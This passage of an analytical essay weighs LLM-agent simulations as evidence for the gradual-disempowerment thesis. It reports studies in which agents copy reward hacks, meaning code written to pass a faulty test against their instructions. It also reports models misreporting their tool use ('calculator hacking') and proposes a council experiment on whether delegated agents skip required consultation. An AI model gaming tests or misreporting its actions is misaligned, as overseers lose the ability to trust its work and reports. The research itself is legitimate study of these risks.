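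The circumstances also helped. The quarter was already more than half over, the government had announced the lockdown, and the researchers had estimates of how hard it would hit each industry, so they only had to work out how a known shock would spread over a few weeks. Someone forecasting the effects of AI over twenty years would have to forecast the shock too.

### Economies run by language models

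No simulated economy with language-model agents has a record comparable to these. *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware LLM-Driven Generative System* (Chen and Chen, 2026) comes closest to claiming one. In its system, SAMAS, 100 agents with different jobs and incomes decide how much to work and spend. SAMAS scores 81.5 percent for "volatility realism". Its "turning-point hit rate", for the timing of booms and recessions, is 42.5 percent with daily steps, 64.8 percent with monthly and 70.9 percent with yearly.

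These scores are hard to interpret. The first measures how closely the statistical properties of simulated GDP and prices resemble those of real data, but the paper gives no formula and doesn't name the country or the years. A simulation can also have realistic volatility and be useless as a forecast. For example, shifting the real GDP figures two years later would keep the swings the right size but put every recession at the wrong time. The hit rate is closer to a test of forecasting, but a system could get a perfect hit rate by predicting a turning point every month, and the paper doesn't report false alarms.

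*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a more detailed economy but makes a more modest claim. Up to 1,000 households live in a city with firms, a government and a central bank for 15 simulated years. The researchers checked whether the simulation reproduced a list of well-known economic regularities, such as unemployment rising when growth slows and richer households spending a smaller share of their income on food. It reproduced all of them. But they write in their ethics statement that the simulation has not been calibrated quantitatively and "does not constitute a prediction of reality".

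That caution is right, because some of the regularities may follow from the simulation's rules. Households in SimCity must spend a minimum on certain essentials. If food is one of them and the minimum is 300 a month, it takes 30 percent of an income of 1,000 but 10 percent of an income of 3,000. The share spent on food would then tend to fall as income rises, whatever the agents were like.

The same problem affects an experiment relevant to AI and jobs. The researchers switched firms' needs entirely from physical labour to computing skills, and a wide income gap opened between workers with the two kinds of skill. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a gap was to be expected once the researchers had made one group's skills worthless.

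### Can a model forecast what it has already read?

Wu and colleagues warned that a language model's training data may already include the outcome being forecast. SAMAS relies on such data, since its agents are supposed to draw on accounts of the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis and act cautiously when similar signs appear. If such a system reproduces the 2008 recession, nobody can tell whether it could have predicted the recession without those accounts.

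Checking a simulation against known facts is still useful, but more for ruling out bad simulations than for showing that one is accurate. For example, a simulated economy in which people buy more of everything as prices rise is clearly broken.

The cleanest test is to forecast figures that haven't been released yet. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models with web search estimate sixteen American statistics, such as inflation and new home sales, every hour until the official release. They kept the models running for five more days, and the estimates jumped to the published numbers. In a test on old data, where the numbers are already public, this would have looked like accurate forecasting.

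Each model's score compares its estimates with the consensus of professional economists, giving more weight to figures that move the stock market. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the economists, and 1 means its estimates were perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie with the economists, and the other three models did worse. In a later test, a team of agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.020, compared with −0.080 for the same model working alone. These models are no longer the best available. The main limitation is that most of the statistics come out once a month and GDP only once a quarter, so a track record builds slowly however many estimates the models make.

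These agents read the news and estimated a number, as an economist would, rather than living in a simulated society. Their success is therefore little evidence of whether a town of agents would produce the right number by working and shopping.

Zhang and colleagues, who simulated Chicago's neighbourhoods, also had 250,000 simulated households respond to monthly news over 75 months and compared the results with official indices of consumer confidence. Each month, the software gave the households only data published by then. This doesn't remove what the language model learned in training, so the months after its training data ends are the best test. They used the same design to compare a simulation of 300 firms with surveys of purchasing managers. They ran each simulation only once.

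### OpenAI's forecasts of its own models

A much more successful simulation forecasts how often a new AI model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers removed identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies was the forecast, and the researchers measured the same share in real traffic after the release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

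The forecasts predicted the direction of large changes well. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 percent), compared with 7 (54 percent) for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. When the change was smaller, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases, little better than chance.

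Predicted and actual rates also correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast of no change would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

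The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the software in the simulation and in the real product. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

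Several things made such accuracy possible. The new model already existed, so the researchers could test the system itself. They also had a representative sample of the situations it would face, because people ask ChatGPT much the same things from one month to the next. This let them measure how common each circumstance in the transport formula was instead of guessing. Public chats from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, gave less accurate forecasts than recent private ones. Real conversations also gave the model few signs that it was being tested. A detector labelled at least 98.9 percent of conventional test runs as tests but only about 5 percent of real conversations, and the share for simulated conversations was much closer to that for real ones.

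The researchers warn that the method may fail if people start using AI differently or if a new model can do fundamentally new things. Gradual disempowerment would involve both.

### Forecasting one history

OpenAI can check its forecasts within weeks of a release and try again with the next model. Researchers can check a forecast that people's share of income will fall by ten percentage points by 2046 only once, in 2046. Repeating the Austrian test with 39 twenty-year forecasts that don't overlap would take 780 years. Researchers could use shorter periods, but they would have to assume that errors over two years show how large the errors will be over twenty. In the Pokhara town, a forecast based on two weeks of wealth rankings was wrong by half after 26 weeks.

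The agents will also change, so a simulation that runs to 2040 has to use today's models in place of ones that don't exist yet. Calibration similarly relies on present-day data. The Austrian model takes each industry's output per worker from official statistics, but AI that replaces workers would change that number.

People also react to forecasts. A forecast that wages will collapse may lead a government to tax AI or pay people an income, which may prevent the collapse and make the forecast look wrong. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, for example if firms replace their workers early because they expect their rivals to do so. In the simulated Austria, firms plan production according to the growth they expect, and Poledna and colleagues point out that such expectations can be nearly self-fulfilling. But their agents learn only from past data, while real firms and voters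 also read forecasts.

A forecaster can try to avoid this by predicting only what will happen if policy stays the same. But policy won't stay the same for twenty years, so nobody will be able to score that forecast.

### Direction without a date

Despite these objections, a researcher can still make a weaker claim, that one change moves an outcome in a certain direction if other things stay equal. For instance, AI agents that can see one another's prices may compete less than agents that can't. This doesn't mean that prices will rise, since new competitors or a new law could have a larger effect in the opposite direction. The claim is defensible if it holds across models, prompts and market rules, and if something similar has happened in a real market.

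Comparisons are often more reliable than estimates of amounts. With the old WildChat conversations, OpenAI's estimates of how often a model misbehaved were typically wrong by a factor of more than two, but they still correctly showed which of two models behaved better about 64 percent of the time. A simulation might likewise show which of two rules for an online marketplace leaves customers better off, even if the simulated prices are unrealistic.

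OpenAI's results suggest that the expected change should also be large compared with ordinary ups and downs. Labour's share of American business output has fallen by an average of only 0.2 percentage points a year since 1960, so even a simulation that got the long-term direction right would often be wrong about a single year.

Researchers can also forecast the early steps of a long process. Each quarter, they could predict how many workers AI-using firms will employ per million dollars of sales, publish the prediction before the data come out, and then restart the simulation from the real figures. After five years they would have twenty scored forecasts. Bad scores would give them a reason to doubt the simulated mechanism long before 2046, although good scores wouldn't justify a forecast for that year.

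## Which parts of the gradual disempowerment argument can be tested this way?

A simulation may help test an argument about why a trend would occur even if it can't forecast the trend. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on six claims. They call an economy or a government "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, individually or collectively.

| | Claim | What it concerns | What a toy society could do |
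|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large systems such as economies and governments broadly reward and produce what people want, but this is neither automatic nor inherent | People and today's institutions | Almost nothing |
| 2 | Two things keep these systems aligned: deliberate acts such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought | Links between people and institutions | Show that such a link can work under the simulation's rules |
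| 3 | If the systems rely less on human labour and thought, people become less able to align them in either way, and outcomes may drift from what people want | Links between people and institutions | Identify a mechanism, if real people take part |
| 4 | Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively | AI agents | Show that this is possible and identify a mechanism |
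| 5 | The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen misalignment in others | Links between institutions | Show that this is possible |
| 6 | If the systems become increasingly misaligned, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe | Humanity's future | Nothing about how likely, permanent or bad this would be |

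A simulated town can't show whether markets and governments broadly serve people today, because that is a question about the real world. A simulation could show that an economy can thrive without serving people, but a programmer could get the same result by writing firms that trade only with one another.

The claim about what keeps institutions aligned is easy to build into a simulation but hard to test with one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A simulated government programmed to maximise tax revenue will build schools if every 100 it spends on them brings in 150 in taxes from better-paid workers. If AI does most of the work and the same spending brings in only 30, the government will stop. Both results follow directly from the programmer's rule, and real officials may have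 other reasons to build schools, such as caring about children. The simulation is more informative if AI agents hold the offices and nobody tells them to maximise revenue, because it then tests how those agents treat people who are no longer useful to the government.

The argument centres on the claim that people lose control as institutions need them less. Part of this claim is nearly true by definition, because people who are no longer needed lose the leverage that being needed gave them. The other part, that voting and consumer choice also weaken, could be false. Citizens who pay no tax can still vote, and a government may still respect the result. Researchers could test this second part by making an institution rely less on people, leaving their formal rights unchanged, and measuring whether their wishes still change its decisions.

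Direct use is best suited to testing the claim that AI will follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. The AI sellers that kept their prices aligned, for example, did what the market rewarded at their customers' expense. But testing the full claim requires a comparison with people facing the same incentives, which few of these simulations include.

The claim that misalignment spreads between institutions has historical support. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both government policy and attitudes to smoking. They also warn that using one institution to correct another can backfire. If AI does most of the work and the state pays everyone an income, people have money but depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. In a simulation with both an economy and a government, misalignment could spread from the economy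 to the government, or voters could use a healthy government to repair the economy. The result could depend on how much policy the builders let a firm's money buy. They could find out how much influence firms need before misalignment spreads, but not how much firms have in any real country.

The final claim combines a forecast with a value judgement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that permanent disempowerment requires both losing influence and permanently having no realistic way to regain it. A simulation can produce a loss of influence. But if simulated people don't regain it in a thousand simulated years, this shows only that they didn't do so under that simulation's rules, whereas a claim of permanence covers everything people might ever try.

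People can also watch the same simulation and disagree about whether it ended badly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the thesis, argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI were aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent. It also predicts that, without misaligned AI, a small group of owners and officials would stay in control, so power would be concentrated but not everyone would be disempowered. Researchers could measure who still has influence at the end of a run, but not how much it matters that others have lost theirs.

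### How cheating spreads among AI agents

The strongest result so far from direct use concerns bad incentives. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments, with the design, main analysis and predictions set before the data were collected. The experiments used six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, a total that counts each agent in the longer experiments once per round.

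Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code contained a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. But the software accepted any code that passed, so it rewarded agents for breaking the rule.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of agents who saw only honest work. In a live team, a problem that makes one agent likely to cheat probably has the same effect on its teammates, even if they don't see its code, so Vaid's experiments with planted records are better evidence of copying. When the planted record contained one accepted cheat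 instead of none, cheating rose from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. About 80 percent of the agents in the study ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the detailed findings are about that model.

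Agents seem to cheat partly because they take approval as permission. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the tests, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and did not read this. But the record also shows agents a trick that works. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

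Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the habit didn't last. That problem may have been less tempting, though.

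Vaid provides some evidence on Douglas's questions about how ideas spread among AI agents and how well groups escape bad arrangements. A forbidden shortcut can spread among ordinary commercial models, and it spreads most when the system has approved it. Cheating is also harder to stop after approval. When one agent warned the others about the faulty test, 20 percent still cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82 percent did if the system had accepted it. This is good evidence of how cheating can spread and persist among GPT-5.6 Luna agents on this kind of task. It doesn't show how often cheating starts or spreads in real companies, because every task had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

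The study also provides no evidence about human culture, since no people took part. Vaid explains the results with research on how people follow others, but that research doesn't show that people would do the same here. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove a limit on harmful ideas, which used to need healthy communities to carry them. The study doesn't test this, because its agents only copied code for a few rounds.

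*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because its groups included people. In each group, 24 participants described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds, each time seeing a random partner's description. The shared description used words like "rabbit" and "sit" when three of the participants were AI agents, and words like "triangle" and "square" when eighteen were. Once a third of the group were agents, people moved towards the agents' language more than the agents moved towards theirs. People in the group with eighteen agents also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three. However, that group had only six people, and nothing important depended on the shape's name.

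### A town council that can delegate

An experiment on people's control over an institution could use a simulated town council of five people. They meet online twelve times in two hours, each time choosing between two projects that cost the same, such as a clinic and a bus line. Four members earn a cash bonus from one project, picked at random, and the fifth earns one from the other. The researchers therefore know which project most members want, and that preference is randomly assigned.

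In some councils, members may hand future decisions to an AI agent. This earns the town extra money, as faster administration might. The agent can ask members what they want, but every question costs the town money, and its instructions are to keep costs down. A town rule requires it to ask before each decision. Researchers assign 100 councils at random to each of three arms:

- **No delegation.** Members make every decision.
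- **Delegation without enforcement.** The rule exists, but nobody checks.
- **Delegation with enforcement.** An auditor cancels any decision made without asking and fines the town.

In both delegation arms, models from three companies each serve about a third of the councils. The researchers then repeat all three arms with AI agents playing the members. Switching only the enforcement matters because rules alone can change the outcome, as they did in *Artificial Institutions*.

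The researchers publish beforehand how they will measure members' influence. As with the simulated town's road, they measure how much more often councils fund the clinic when most members want it than when most don't. Suppose that at the eighth meeting, councils without delegation fund the clinic in 43 of 50 cases when most members want it and in 8 of 50 when most don't. Influence is then 86 − 16 = 70 percentage points. If councils with unenforced delegation fund it in 33 of 50 and 18 of 50 cases, influence is 66 − 36 = 30 points, which is 40 points lower, with a margin of error of about 23 points. After the eighth meeting, the researchers show members how often decisions went their way, because people may not notice a loss, as in Project Deal. Members can then take decisions back, and the researchers measure influence again at the twelfth meeting.

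| Result | What it would allow researchers to conclude |
|---|---|
| Influence falls with delegation, whether or not anyone enforces the rule | People can lose control through ordinary delegation while keeping their formal powers. This supports the central claim as a mechanism in this setting |
| Influence falls only without enforcement | A rule can prevent the loss here. The thesis would need evidence that real enforcement is likely to weaken |
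| Councils delegate most decisions, but influence doesn't fall | This counts against the central claim, because an institution can rely less on human thought and remain under human control |
| Influence falls but recovers by the last meeting | This counts against the idea that such losses are hard to reverse, at least when somebody points them out |
| Councils rarely delegate | The game's rewards don't persuade people to give up decisions. The effect of heavy delegation remains unknown |
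| Influence falls with only one company's model | The problem may lie in that model and not in delegation to AI generally |
| Human and AI members produce different results | AI stand-ins are a poor guide to how people respond here |

The researchers should also decide beforehand how small a fall in influence they will treat as no fall. With 100 councils per arm and a true influence of 70 points in both arms, the comparison has a margin of error of about 20 points, so a measured difference near zero would rule out a large fall but not a modest one.

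The three human arms need 1,500 people. Two hours each would cost $27,000 at $9 an hour, the rate paid in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026). That experiment also shows why one council per arm isn't enough. The researchers compared how opinions spread through networks of people, of AI agents and of both, and the mixed network ended up the least polarised. But they ran the human and mixed networks only once each. Changing the AI agents' instructions from representing the group's view to giving their own raised average polarisation from 0.36 to 0.57, nearly as much as the gap between the mixed network (0.20) and the human one (0.45).

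Another precedent is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), a preregistered experiment in which Americans tried three ways of discussing AI policy. It measured how satisfied they were and whether they thought the process was fair. A council experiment would also need to measure influence.

The council would test what happens when an institution relies less on human thought, but not what happens when it relies less on human labour, since nobody loses a job. The test also leaves out competition, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to push out those who refuse to delegate to AI. Researchers could add competition by giving the richest towns bigger budgets, though two hours would still be too short to show a slow drift.

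### Better evidence from elsewhere?

History covers real people, laws and armies over centuries, so sceptics can fairly ask why anyone would study a two-hour game instead. States that live on oil money are the closest parallel to states that would live on taxes from AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that oil states become less responsive to their citizens because they depend on them less. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, draws the same comparison, but it goes too far in suggesting that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly rich, and they better illustrate how people can be comfortable and still have little say in government. Norway, which is on Douglas's list of cases to study, has plenty of oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because it was already one when it found the oil.

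Economic theory can describe a distant future that no simulation run will reach. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work and that computing power grows without limit. People still earn wages, but nobody will pay them more than it costs to have computers do the same work. Labour's share of income is therefore at most R/(R + C), where R is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work and C is all the computing power that exists. If R is 100 units, the limit is 50 percent when C is 100 and 1 percent when C is 9,900. This limit applies even though Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than today's.

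The mathematics doesn't show whether people lose influence, because that depends on who owns the computers and whether their ownership is secure. In the essay *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit shares Douglas's complaint about property rights and adds that economists take stable human preferences and human consumers for granted, although advanced AI could change these too. If an analysis relies on ten independent assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 percent. The same objection applies to simulations, which usually contain more assumptions than an economist's model.

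Field data avoid many of these assumptions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated these conversations higher than average. The increase may reflect a change in who gave ratings. The study covers individual chats, not whole institutions.

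Supporters of simulation reply that none of these sources contains AI agents, which is true of history but too strong for field data. Claude's users were talking to a real AI system, and German petrol stations used real pricing software. Theory includes AI only through assumptions about what it can do and what it costs. No field data yet cover an economy or government that runs mostly on AI agents. A simulation can contain a small one, but only by leaving out most of the world around it.

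Simulations, historical cases and other kinds of evidence can expose mistakes in one another. For example, before simulating a state funded by AI revenue, researchers could simulate one funded by oil and check whether it can turn out like either Norway or Saudi Arabia, depending on its starting institutions. The models' training data covers both countries, so they might simply reproduce the known outcomes, and this check could only rule out bad simulations.

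Field data could show whether Vaid's result holds in real workplaces. A software company could look for cases where an automatic check accepted a forbidden shortcut, and see whether other agents on that project began using the shortcut more often than agents on projects where the check caught it.

Experiments could show which field data are worth collecting. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. In the council experiment, researchers would know both how many decisions members had delegated and how much influence they still had. If members' influence often stayed high when AI made nearly all the decisions, AI's share of decisions would be a poor warning sign, and governments would need to measure whether decisions still change when people want something different.
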